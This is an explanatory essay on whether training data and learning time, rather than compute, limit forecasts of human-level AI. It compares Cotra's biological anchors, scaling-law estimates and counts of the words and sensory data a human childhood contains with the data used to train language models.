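# Learning time and data, rather than compute, as the limit in forecasts of human-level AI

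## What it means for learning time to be the limit

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do what people can do, treat computing power as the main unknown. Today's AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets these numbers through training, in which it works through a very large number of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. Training takes a huge amount of arithmetic. A forecaster can estimate how much of it human-level ability would need, project how quickly it is getting cheaper, and use the two to estimate a date. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 report usually called "biological anchors" because it uses the human brain as a yardstick. Her milestone was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial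 revolution did.

A rival group of arguments holds that the limit will be experience, which learning requires as well as computing power. Some experience is scarce or slow to collect, some takes years to show whether a decision was good, and some is useless to a learner who has not mastered something else first. Faster chips would not make a clinical trial end sooner, for example. Compute forecasters recognize this problem. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of Cotra's report, Holden Karnofsky grants that the method may be too optimistic because it assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, and that giving the AI a huge number of tries at the relevant task may also be prohibitively hard.

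### How data enters the compute bill

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For language models, which learn by predicting the next fragment of a text, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple way to estimate it. The fragments are called tokens, and most are a little shorter than a word. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

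training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × (10¹² parameters) × (2 × 10¹³ tokens) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Active parameters are the ones a model uses on any one token, which in many current models are only a fraction of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

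Data is therefore one of the factors of compute, so a forecast of compute is also partly a forecast of data. How much more data a hundredfold rise in compute requires depends on how the increase is divided between model size and text. On Kaplan and colleagues' fits, most of it should go into bigger models, and the text needs to grow only about three and a half times. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, found instead that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, so the same rise in compute requires ten times the text.

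That correction made the supply of text a serious question. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites growth of about 3 per cent a year in web text, against a fourfold yearly growth in the compute that labs use to train on it. Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, counts about 300 trillion tokens of useful public human text. If compute quadruples every year and training data grows as the square root of compute, token counts double every year. A lab that starts from 20 trillion tokens would then reach DePue's total in about four years.

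### Finding the binding constraint

The binding constraint is the input that would bring human-level AI forward the most if it alone were increased. The test is to double each input separately and compare how much sooner human-level AI would arrive.

One can calculate the test's result from Kaplan and colleagues' fitted equation, using the model's prediction error (its "loss") in place of the milestone. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens of text, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 0.6 per cent and doubling the text lowers it by about 5 per cent, so data is the limit. If the same model has 20 billion tokens, doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 3.7 per cent and doubling the text lowers it by little more than 1 per cent, so model size is the limit. Later work has revised the constants, but which input is the limit still depends on how much of each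 the lab already has, and it can change from one year to the next.

At a fixed model size, doubling the training tokens also doubles the compute, so the calculation above does not cleanly separate data from compute. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, separates them by splitting the token count into the number of *distinct* tokens and the number of passes the model makes over them. This split makes it possible to describe a lab that has plenty of compute but is short of data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) formally defines this case as one where the distinct text is fixed, compute is unlimited, and the lab may use that compute for more passes, a larger model or stronger regularization (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its examples).

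The test also doesn't account for price. A lab might benefit most from twice as much first-rate text and be unable to buy it at any price, whereas it could get twice as many chips by spending more money.

"Time" also has several meanings in these arguments. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second, however fast the hardware runs. People read three or four words a second, so the 20 trillion tokens in the example above amount to more than a hundred thousand subjective years of nonstop reading. Wall-clock time is the calendar time the run takes, which is a matter of months. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are not economically worthwhile, expects leading developers to reach that length around 2027, and attributes about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018 to longer runs. Serial time is the part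 of learning that extra machines cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before. Even a modest amount of serial time may therefore delay a lab that can handle a vast amount of subjective time by splitting it among many machines.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that experience will hold AI back may mean any of four things, and evidence against one often doesn't refute the others.

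The claim may be that *too little data exists*. DePue's 300 trillion tokens are a limit of this kind. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks the shortage is far worse outside programming, because people have described most jobs and given advice about them without recording the steps involved in doing them. His example is the board game Dominion. The web is full of strategy guides for it, and the model Claude writes compellingly about the game but does not play it well. Steady progress without growth in the stock of human-made data would count against this claim, as would a model becoming good at a job for which hardly any records exist.

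A different objection is that *data cannot be gathered fast enough*, because the records could exist but would take years to make. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers a version of this objection, in which AI would need millions of step-by-step examples of every job and collecting them would take years or decades. It replies that a learner that needed no more examples than a person does could have them within a few months. It would count against the objection if collection sped up as a firm spent more on it. A thousand accountants who record their screens produce in a day what one would produce in about four working years, and where collection can be divided among people like this, its slowness is mostly a matter of money. A fall in the number of examples each new skill requires would also count against the objection.

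Even with unlimited places to practise, *feedback on each lesson could take too long*. Karnofsky notes that a million tries at a task that takes an hour cost far more than a million tries at one that takes a second. Cotra's report accounts for this with the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI describes as the data required to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. A similar problem already exists in reinforcement learning, where a model practises by trial and error on tasks with automatic scoring. According to Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the longest chains of reasoning would yield less than one bit of information per 10,000 tokens. Skill at long tasks that came from practice on short ones would count against the claim that slow feedback limits learning. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that learns only to add a good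 next sentence to a half-finished essay, and can then write whole essays by doing so repeatedly.

Finally, some people hold that *lessons must come one after another*, as arithmetic comes before algebra. If they are right, a thousand copies of a learner would finish no sooner than one. The claim is weaker where material works as well in shuffled order, or where training speeds up in proportion to the number of machines. Learning to predict fresh text comes close to that proportional speedup. On Kaplan and colleagues' fits, a billionfold increase in efficiently allocated compute would less than double the number of training steps that must run in sequence. But text is an easy case because all of it is available from the start, whereas someone learning to run a company faces problems next year that depend partly on this year's decisions.

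### When compute can stand in for data

A lab with many chips and not enough data can often use extra compute to make up for the shortage, most simply by training on the same text more than once. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. Better methods make more passes useful. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1 billion tokens, Min raised the optimal number of passes from 8 to 32, mainly by updating the model on smaller batches and cutting the documents into new sequences on each pass.

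The lab can also train a larger model, since larger models reach a given loss from fewer examples, or train several models and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues combined these measures with repetition and much stronger regularization on a dataset of 200 million tokens. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well, even with unlimited compute. This saving is useful but limited. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel derives a limit of the same order from the Chinchilla results. He calculates that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data to reach the same loss, because adding parameters does not reduce the part of the loss that depends only on data.

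Labs can go further and use compute to generate practice. In reinforcement learning, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a task, a program checks them, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Dwarkesh describes this as a way to make data out of compute. It works only if something can check the answers and the model already succeeds sometimes, which is why, on his account, labs still pay large numbers of experts in every field for worked examples. Where both conditions hold, and extra compute can produce the missing practice, compute may well be the limit by the doubling test, even if everyone is complaining about data.

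A lab may have enough compute for a training run but be unable to wait for it to finish. Min extrapolates to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens of text. To learn nearly everything it could from that text, the model would need about 214 passes. By the formula above, this comes to roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the largest known run, and it would occupy only about 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. But it would take 22.6 years, because the best results come from small batches, which require some 340 million updates in a row. Spreading the model over eight times as many chips would speed this up by a factor of 3.75 at most, which still leaves six years. Larger batches would shorten the run, but the model would learn less from the same text. Min rightly calls the numbers illustrative, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters and the largest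 dataset had 3 billion tokens.

If Reed is right, some shortages can't be relieved by a trade of this kind. He doubts that any AI company could tell from its own data which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He also doubts that a simulation could supply the answer, because in many fields the relevant facts exist only once real customers, voters or opponents react. He thinks practice in these fields has to happen in the world, one step after another. Others dispute how many skills are like this, but for any that are, extra chips would not help because the data they need would not yet exist.

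### Two meanings of "human-level"

Human-level AI can mean AI that matches human performance after any amount of training, or AI that learns new tasks as quickly as a person does. Karnofsky's description of the target includes both. He lists being as effective as a human at pushing the frontier of science and at learning science from teachers, textbooks and homework.

A data bottleneck can limit how fast a model learns without limiting how well it performs. Dwarkesh notes that data companies hire specialists to turn legacy documents into polished Word files, so that models can learn to do the same. He compares the scale of this training to a person needing decades of courses, hundreds of professors and millions of exercises to learn to tidy up a document. Such learning is very inefficient, but the finished model can do the job for everyone, and the developer can spread the cost over billions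 of sessions. The inefficiency therefore need not stop the model from matching people at the work.

Forethought expects the same pattern in AI research. Its milestone is the point at which an AI company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Forethought thinks data shortages could plausibly delay that point, but it also expects AIs to reach it while still needing much more data than a person to learn a new skill, compensating with speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge.

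The two meanings coincide in jobs where much of the work is new. A developer can train a model in advance for tasks that recur. But if an employee meets problems every day that resemble nothing in the training data, matching that employee's performance requires something like the employee's speed of learning. Dwarkesh puts software engineering in this group, and says he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. As he says, how much of the economy belongs in this group is more a question about jobs than about AI.

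According to both Dwarkesh and Forethought, the labs plan to handle such jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers invent a learner that needs far less data. Reed objects that even a fast learner learns nothing about a job for which there is no data, and that automated researchers confined to a data centre would lack a varied supply of real problems for comparing learning methods.

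## How much experience a human childhood contains

People who think AI needs too much experience usually compare it with a human childhood. By about 18, after something like 100,000 waking hours, most people can read, do a job and learn another one. Language models need far more text than anyone encounters in that time. Their way of learning may be wasteful, in which case a better method could make data shortages much less important. Or evolution may give people a large head start, which developers would have to reproduce somehow. Which explanation is right depends partly on the size of the gap. Some estimates give the model more than a million times as much experience as the child, while others give the child more.

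### Counting words

In June 2026 Dwarkesh estimated that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million words over 100,000 waking hours. He treats a word as one token, which is close enough for this purpose, since the usual ratio of about four tokens to three words would raise the total only to 270 million. He puts the training data of frontier models, the most capable of their time, at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and describes the difference as "close to a million fold".

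His own figures give a wide range:

10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000

200 trillion ÷ 200 million = 1,000,000

Training a model on a million times Dwarkesh's figure for a person would take 200 trillion tokens, two-thirds of the useful public human text by DePue's count. Developers that publish their totals use much less. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. These totals are between 74,000 and 200,000 times Dwarkesh's figure. The leading closed labs may use more, but "about a hundred thousand" is a safer summary than "a million".

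The number of words a person takes in while growing up is uncertain too. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives upper and lower limits. A child in a talkative home hears around a million words a month, or over 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years may reach 400 million. A child in a home with little talk hears around 100,000 words a month and, without much reading, reaches only about 30 million by age 20. Frank stresses that even this child can learn the rules of a new board game at school. If 30 million words are enough, the millionfold gap is right after all, because Qwen 3's training data is 1.2 million times as large.

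Frank's article is also the closest thing to a primary study behind the August 2026 news stories about babies learning language better than AI. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports no new experiment and relies on interviews that *MIT Technology Review* had published the day before. In those interviews, Frank said that toddlers start producing sentences after 10 to 30 million words, and that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would be "a nonsense generator" after the same amount.

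An earlier round of such stories, in 2025, came from *Constructing language*, a theoretical article by the psychologist Caroline Rowland and colleagues, which the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics publicised in *Brains over Bots*. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, Rowland attributes children's advantage to the way they seek out their own experiences, by crawling towards new toys or pointing at whatever interests them. A word that a child hears while looking at the thing it names is presumably more useful for learning than a word on a random web page, a difference that token counts don't measure.

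Most estimates of what children hear extrapolate from short recordings. Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026), in *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, measured it much more directly. They put cameras and microphones in 15 American homes and recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Software then identified and transcribed the minutes in which someone was talking near the infant. This produced about 1,500 to 6,200 hours of speech per child for the eight children whose recordings the team has fully processed.

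*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that used the recordings to train a model of each child's word learning, reports 6 to 27 million words per child. One child, called Coral in the paper, heard roughly 10 million tokens a year, or about 27,000 a day. If Coral was awake for 13 hours a day, that is around 2,000 an hour, which matches Dwarkesh's guess almost exactly. At the same rate, Coral would hear 180 million by the age of 18, not counting anything Coral read.

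These counts have errors in both directions. The microphones missed everything outside the home, and the software caught only 59 per cent of the words that human annotators transcribed. (Two annotators who transcribed the same noisy clip agreed with each other no better than this.) The totals also include conversations between adults that the child may have ignored. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* reports that children in every group studied heard more speech between adults than speech meant for them.

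In 2019 Marisa Casillas and colleagues found that children under three in a Tseltal Mayan community in Mexico heard only 3.6 minutes of speech addressed to them per hour, about a third of the North American estimate. The children still began to use single words, and then to combine them, at the usual ages. At 150 words a minute, they heard 540 words an hour. If only speech addressed to the child counted, the gap with language models would be nearly four times as wide as with Dwarkesh's figure of 2,000 words an hour. His figure is a fair estimate for a talkative home if overheard speech counts too.

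### Counting what the senses carry

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data reaches the brain in the first four years:

2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes a second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

He compared this with a language model's 10 trillion tokens, which take up 2 × 10¹³ bytes at two bytes each. By this count, the four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data as the model.

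LeCun's rate for each fibre is probably too high. Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated from them that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits for each fibre, while LeCun assumed 10 bytes. The two eyes also see mostly the same things. If the second eye adds a fifth to what the first one sends, the four-year-old's total falls to about 86 trillion bytes. Text collections have meanwhile grown, and the largest published ones, at 40 trillion tokens, take up 80 trillion bytes. With these corrections, a four-year-old has received about as much data as the largest collections contain, and an 18-year-old about seven times as much.

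Dwarkesh's own estimate for all the senses together is much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. A total of 100 billion would be only about 280 tokens per waking second. His estimate is probably lower because sensory data is very repetitive. During ten minutes in a familiar kitchen, a child's optic nerves carry about seven billion bits, and the child learns almost nothing from most of them. Nobody knows how much to reduce the totals to account for this repetition, so they are much less reliable than word counts. Many current models also train on images and video, and a fair comparison would have to count that data too.

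The table compares these estimates with the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen 3.

| What is counted | Total by about age 20 | Qwen 3's training data compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| Words, home with little talk and no reading (Frank) | 30 million | 1.2 million times as much |
| Words heard and seen (Dwarkesh) | 200 million | 180,000 times as much |
| Words, talkative home and two or three books a week (Frank) | 400 million | 90,000 times as much |
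| All the senses, in tokens (Dwarkesh) | 10 billion to hundreds of billions | 3,600 times as much, falling to under 360 |
| Optic nerve data, in bytes (LeCun's method, corrected) | 540 trillion | About an eighth as much |

Dwarkesh points out that losing a major sense isn't a severe intellectual handicap, as it would be if the quantity of sensory data explained human intelligence. Blind and deaf people may lack skills that depend directly on the missing sense, but their general intelligence is the same as everyone else's. LeCun's calculation counts only the optic nerve, so by that measure a child born blind has received no data, yet the child grows up to reason, study and work like other people.

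This is good evidence against counting bytes, but weaker evidence against the idea that the senses help people learn language, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears people talk about what is happening. Frank's version of the sensory explanation is that experience gives words something to refer to, and touch and hearing can do that for many words.

Dwarkesh adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. He gives no count to support this, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a great deal of language. But deaf children who get no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulties with language. So people can apparently do without most of the sensory data, but they seem to need some language early on.

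### Whether evolution did the pretraining

A common objection to all these comparisons is that they leave out most of the human's training. A language model starts with random parameters and gets its general abilities from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. A baby's brain, by contrast, has already been shaped by hundreds of millions of years of natural selection. On this view, evolution was the human's pretraining, and childhood only adapts the result to a particular time and place.

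Dwarkesh replies that the genome is too small for this. Pretraining produces a full set of parameters, which for a frontier model takes up terabytes, and he gives the size of the human genome as 3 gigabytes. That figure is four times too large. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 0.75 gigabytes

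The correction strengthens his argument. He guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill 5,000 gigabytes, nearly 7,000 times the capacity of the genome. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so DNA could not list their strengths individually either. A baby can't have inherited the equivalent of trillions of tokens of facts, because even a genome that stored only text, at two bytes a token, would hold just 375 million tokens. That is slightly fewer than Frank's most avid reader meets by the age of 20.

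But a small amount of inherited information may still save a very large amount of data. The fact that objects still exist when hidden can be stated in one sentence, but a learner starting from nothing might need a great many hours of video to work it out. Frank mentions a theory that infants are born with "core knowledge" of this kind about objects, agents and events, and another that the brain's structure merely makes such ideas quick to learn. The genome has room for either, and although its size limits how much a baby can know at birth, it doesn't limit how much faster the baby learns as a result.

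Dwarkesh accepts part of this. He thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but that the brain still does the equivalent of parameter training within one lifetime. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives a detailed version in Asterisk, based on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with very little knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed from birth and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

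Survival and reproduction come far too late to be useful as rewards during childhood. In Byrnes's theory, evolution therefore added many intermediate rewards, such as pleasure in play and exploration. It also gave babies crude detectors that work before any learning, including one that responds to faces. A young squirrel has a similar cortex but attends to acorns, while a baby who finds faces and voices interesting will spend its waking hours on the best available material for learning language.

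Marblestone cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. If the theory is right, evolution's detailed work should be in these regions. Marblestone admits that nobody has come close to confirming the details.

If this account is broadly correct, evolution's contribution is more like the design work a lab does before a training run than the run itself. That would help developers who are short of data, since a lab that understood the brain's reward signals might copy them in a modest amount of code. But no lab has a list of those signals. Evolution found them by testing animals over their whole lives, and a developer who had to repeat that search might need an enormous amount of compute, which is the idea behind the evolution anchor in Cotra's report.

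### Whether fairer comparisons close the gap

Some people go further and argue that most of the gap would disappear if both learners started with equal experience. The most striking comparisons involve a person with years of general experience and a network with none. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much that experience helps by disguising a simple platform game. They replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, for example, and filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces a player could stand on. Without the main visual clues to objects, players took more than twenty minutes to finish instead of under two, and their exploration became almost random. The researchers also tried a learning program on a smaller game of the same type. Making the objects unrecognisable hardly affected it, because it had started with no information about what ladders or spikes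 do.

The experiment shows that a good part of the players' quick learning came from what they already knew. It does not show how people would do with no prior knowledge, because the players still had many advantages over the program, such as knowing that objects persist and that actions have effects.

The argument applies to AI as well. After pretraining, a language model can often pick up a new notation from a single example, or use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the manual once. A network without pretraining could do neither. Labs have also had little commercial reason to make pretraining use less data, because until recently it was cheaper to add text than to learn more from each page. The models are smaller than the brain, and larger models need fewer examples, but scaling laws suggest that size alone would close only a small part of the gap.

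Dwarkesh says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. He acknowledges that the teenager also has 16 years of experience of the physical world, but says Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data even counting those years.

Dwarkesh's estimate can be checked roughly against driving data. A sixteen-year-old has been awake for about 89,000 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, which at 25 miles an hour is 8 million hours, or 90 times the teenager's total. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software, which at the same speed is 4,500 times the teenager's total. Only Tesla's figure falls within Dwarkesh's range, though Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both companies' totals include a lot of driving done after the cars were competent, so the companies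 may have needed much less than his estimate implies, but they still needed far more than 20 hours.

The car's computer accounts for some of the remaining difference. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the teenager's brain has about 3,000 times as many. The companies also want a system safe enough to sell to millions of people, whereas someone with 20 hours of practice is still a beginner.

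If years of general experience explained why teenagers learn to drive so quickly, a company could train an existing learning algorithm on 16 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, give it 30 hours in a car, and get a competent driver. That would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, and nobody has managed it. Defenders of current methods can reply that no one has yet paid for the experiment, or that the model would be too big for a car, though it could still prove the point by running in a data centre and driving in a simulator. Until someone does this, driving is evidence that existing algorithms lack something, even after allowing for the teenager's earlier experience.

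Dwarkesh's best argument compares models with educated adults, so it does not depend on how much experience a childhood contains. Suppose the trillions of tokens in pretraining only bring a model to the level that evolution gave people. The model should then learn its next skill from about as few examples as an educated adult needs. Instead, he says, each new skill takes worked examples from hundreds of experts, whereas a programmer does not need 100 professors to learn another language.

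His evidence is that the companies selling this material advertise jobs and have billions of dollars in revenue. This shows that labs buy a lot of data for each skill, but labs might do so even if a model could learn adequately from much less, because a small gain in reliability is valuable to a company with millions of customers. The labs may also be teaching dozens of variations on a job, while the student learns one. The model that reads a manual and then uses the software has, in a sense, learned a skill from one textbook.

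But that kind of learning usually ends with the session. The model's parameters have not changed, so the next user's copy must read the manual again, and a long apprenticeship would not fit in the model's context window. A person who spends a month learning a new programming language retains it and builds on it. A fairer comparison would be to choose a skill absent from the model's training data, give the model and an educated adult the same textbook and few dozen exercises, and test both a month later without the book. If the model did as well, Dwarkesh would be wrong about how much training further skills require. If it needed hundreds of tutors to catch up, neither evolution nor the lack of a childhood could fully explain the gap.

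## The lifetime anchor: pricing a childhood in computation

A forecaster can estimate how many FLOP a computer would need to do the work a brain does during childhood, then compare that total with a training run. Ajeya Cotra made this estimate in her 2020 report on biological anchors. The total was so low that a technology company could easily have paid for it that year, which she took as evidence that the real requirement was much higher. In 2021 Steven Byrnes replied that the estimate could be about right, or even too high, if the brain learns by a method that nobody has discovered yet. If he is correct, chips stopped being the limit some years ago, and AI instead lacks a way to learn from a childhood's worth of experience.

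### Six estimates in one report

The forecast depends on how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, worked out six hypotheses, each based on a biological fact, and gave each a probability of being the right guide. For three of them, Cotra supposes an ordinary neural network that does about ten times as much arithmetic per subjective second as a brain, and extrapolates from existing networks how much data it would need. These three differ only in the effective horizon length, which is how long the learner waits to find out whether a change was an improvement. The genome anchor is similar, except that the model has only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra estimates the total compute directly, without assuming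 a model size.

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome anchor | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
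| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution anchor | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation in all the relevant brains alive at a typical moment. She assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, which does perhaps 10,000 FLOP a second, and that the average population was 10²¹. The product, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the computation needed to repeat evolution's search for a good learner, whereas the lifetime anchor covers only running the learner once someone has it. Before adjustments, the evolution figure is 10¹⁷ times larger. This kind of forecast therefore depends far more on what a baby inherits, and how hard that is to copy,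 than on how many words a child hears.

### The sum itself

Cotra takes the brain's speed to be 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a central estimate from a report by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. Counting synapses is one way to reach it. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs several operations to imitate each signal, 10¹⁵ is near the middle of the range. Cotra then allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for an infant to grow into an adult at peak productivity:

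10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping at another age would make little difference to the total. Counting only the 100,000 waking hours of the first 18 years gives 3.6 × 10²³ operations. The brain's speed is much less certain. Figures a hundred times higher or lower are defensible, and the total changes in proportion.

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the video game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019, which Cotra estimates cost around $1 million. At the same price per FLOP, the computation in a childhood would have cost a modest sum of about $10 million.

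The usual formula for training compute gives a similar answer. Suppose a network had one parameter for each of 10¹⁴ synapses and read 200 million words, which is Dwarkesh's estimate of what a person hears and sees while growing up:

6 × 10¹⁴ parameters × (2 × 10⁸ tokens) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

This is about an eighth of Cotra's figure, which is close for estimates as rough as these. It also shows that the lifetime anchor describes a training run in which an enormous network learns from very little data.

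### Why Cotra raised it a thousandfold

Cotra did not expect 10²⁴ FLOP to be enough to train a transformative model. She multiplied the figure by about 1,000, partly because existing models already needed more experience than one life contains and still had not come close to transforming the economy. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which at human reading speed is 100 billion subjective seconds, or 100 lifetimes. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of practice, and AlphaStar had 10,000.

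Her figure for GPT-3 makes the model look better than it should, because she counts a lifetime as 32 years of reading day and night, or 3 billion words. By Dwarkesh's estimate of 200 million words, GPT-3 had the language experience of 1,500 people.

Inefficiency also compounds, because a network that does ten times as much arithmetic as the brain per second of experience will probably have more parameters and, on Cotra's reading of the evidence, will then need more data. (Larger networks reach a given loss from fewer examples, but they need more to make full use of their size.) Increasing the model's arithmetic per second tenfold therefore increases the total roughly a hundredfold. The factor of 1,000 gives a developer 10²⁷ FLOP, enough to train a model that does ten times the brain's arithmetic per second on 100 subjective lifetimes of experience, about as much as GPT-3 had.

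Another reason is that babies may be born with some knowledge. Cotra thinks developers might be able to build this knowledge into a model, but working out how might take a lot of trial and error, or the model might have to spend the first part of its training learning it.

Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's technical advisers, compared several artefacts with their natural counterparts. The artefacts tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, and 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought that the brain's speed resembled the energy needed to run an artefact and a lifetime of learning resembled the energy needed to make one, so she expected the lifetime anchor to need the larger correction.

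She calls the final choice of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrary" and spreads her probabilities very widely around it. If the lifetime anchor is the right guide, she gives about a 50 per cent chance that 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough, with a long tail of much larger requirements.

### Why she gave it 5 per cent

A distribution that wide includes many amounts of compute that someone had already used or could easily have bought. Cotra reasoned that if transformative AI needed so little compute, some company would have built it already, or would at least have been making far more money from AI than anyone was in 2020. She therefore set the probability of every requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to zero and left those above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged. Between the two, she reduced the probabilities on a sliding scale, so that a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP kept half its probability.

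These cuts removed about 30 per cent of the probability for the lifetime anchor, about 10 per cent for short-horizon networks, and less than 5 per cent for each of the others. After Cotra rescaled the remaining probability to total 100 per cent, the lifetime anchor's median rose from about 10²⁷ to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

She also counted the lost probability against the hypothesis as a whole. She saw two ways it could be true and thought both unlikely. A transformative model might need only a thousandth of the brain's speed, or less, and also learn from feedback that arrives within seconds. Or researchers might find, within two to five years, how to train a model with around 10¹⁵ parameters on far less data than existing trends implied. Either would have let the world economy's annual growth jump from 3 to 30 per cent without passing through anything in between, and technologies don't usually develop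 that way.

The lifetime anchor had little effect on the forecast because its weight was only 5 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and the result barely changes if only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days is kept.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes's critique depends on four assumptions, which he says he doesn't exactly believe. The first is that the secret of human intelligence is a learning algorithm. The second is that this algorithm differs fundamentally from deep learning, in more than the layout of the network. The third is that people could understand it but have not found it. The fourth is that they will eventually find it and use it to build transformative AI before anyone builds it another way. Under these assumptions, he thinks it plausible (a chance of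 more than 25 per cent) that transformative AI would follow within ten years of the discovery and that training it would cost less than $10 million.

If the assumptions hold, Cotra's comparison with GPT-3 and AlphaStar is no longer persuasive. Those models show how much data deep learning needs, but an algorithm that works like the brain's should learn about as much from a given experience as the brain does, regardless of the scaling laws for other methods. The argument that someone would already have built such a system also fails, because although plenty of companies could have paid for 10²⁴ FLOP in 2020, nobody has found the algorithm.

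Both replies are sound, but they don't show that Cotra made a mistake. She was estimating what developers could do with the algorithms of 2020 and a few years' work on them, and she thought the kind of breakthrough Byrnes describes was unlikely to come that quickly. She and Byrnes mostly disagree about whether his assumptions are true.

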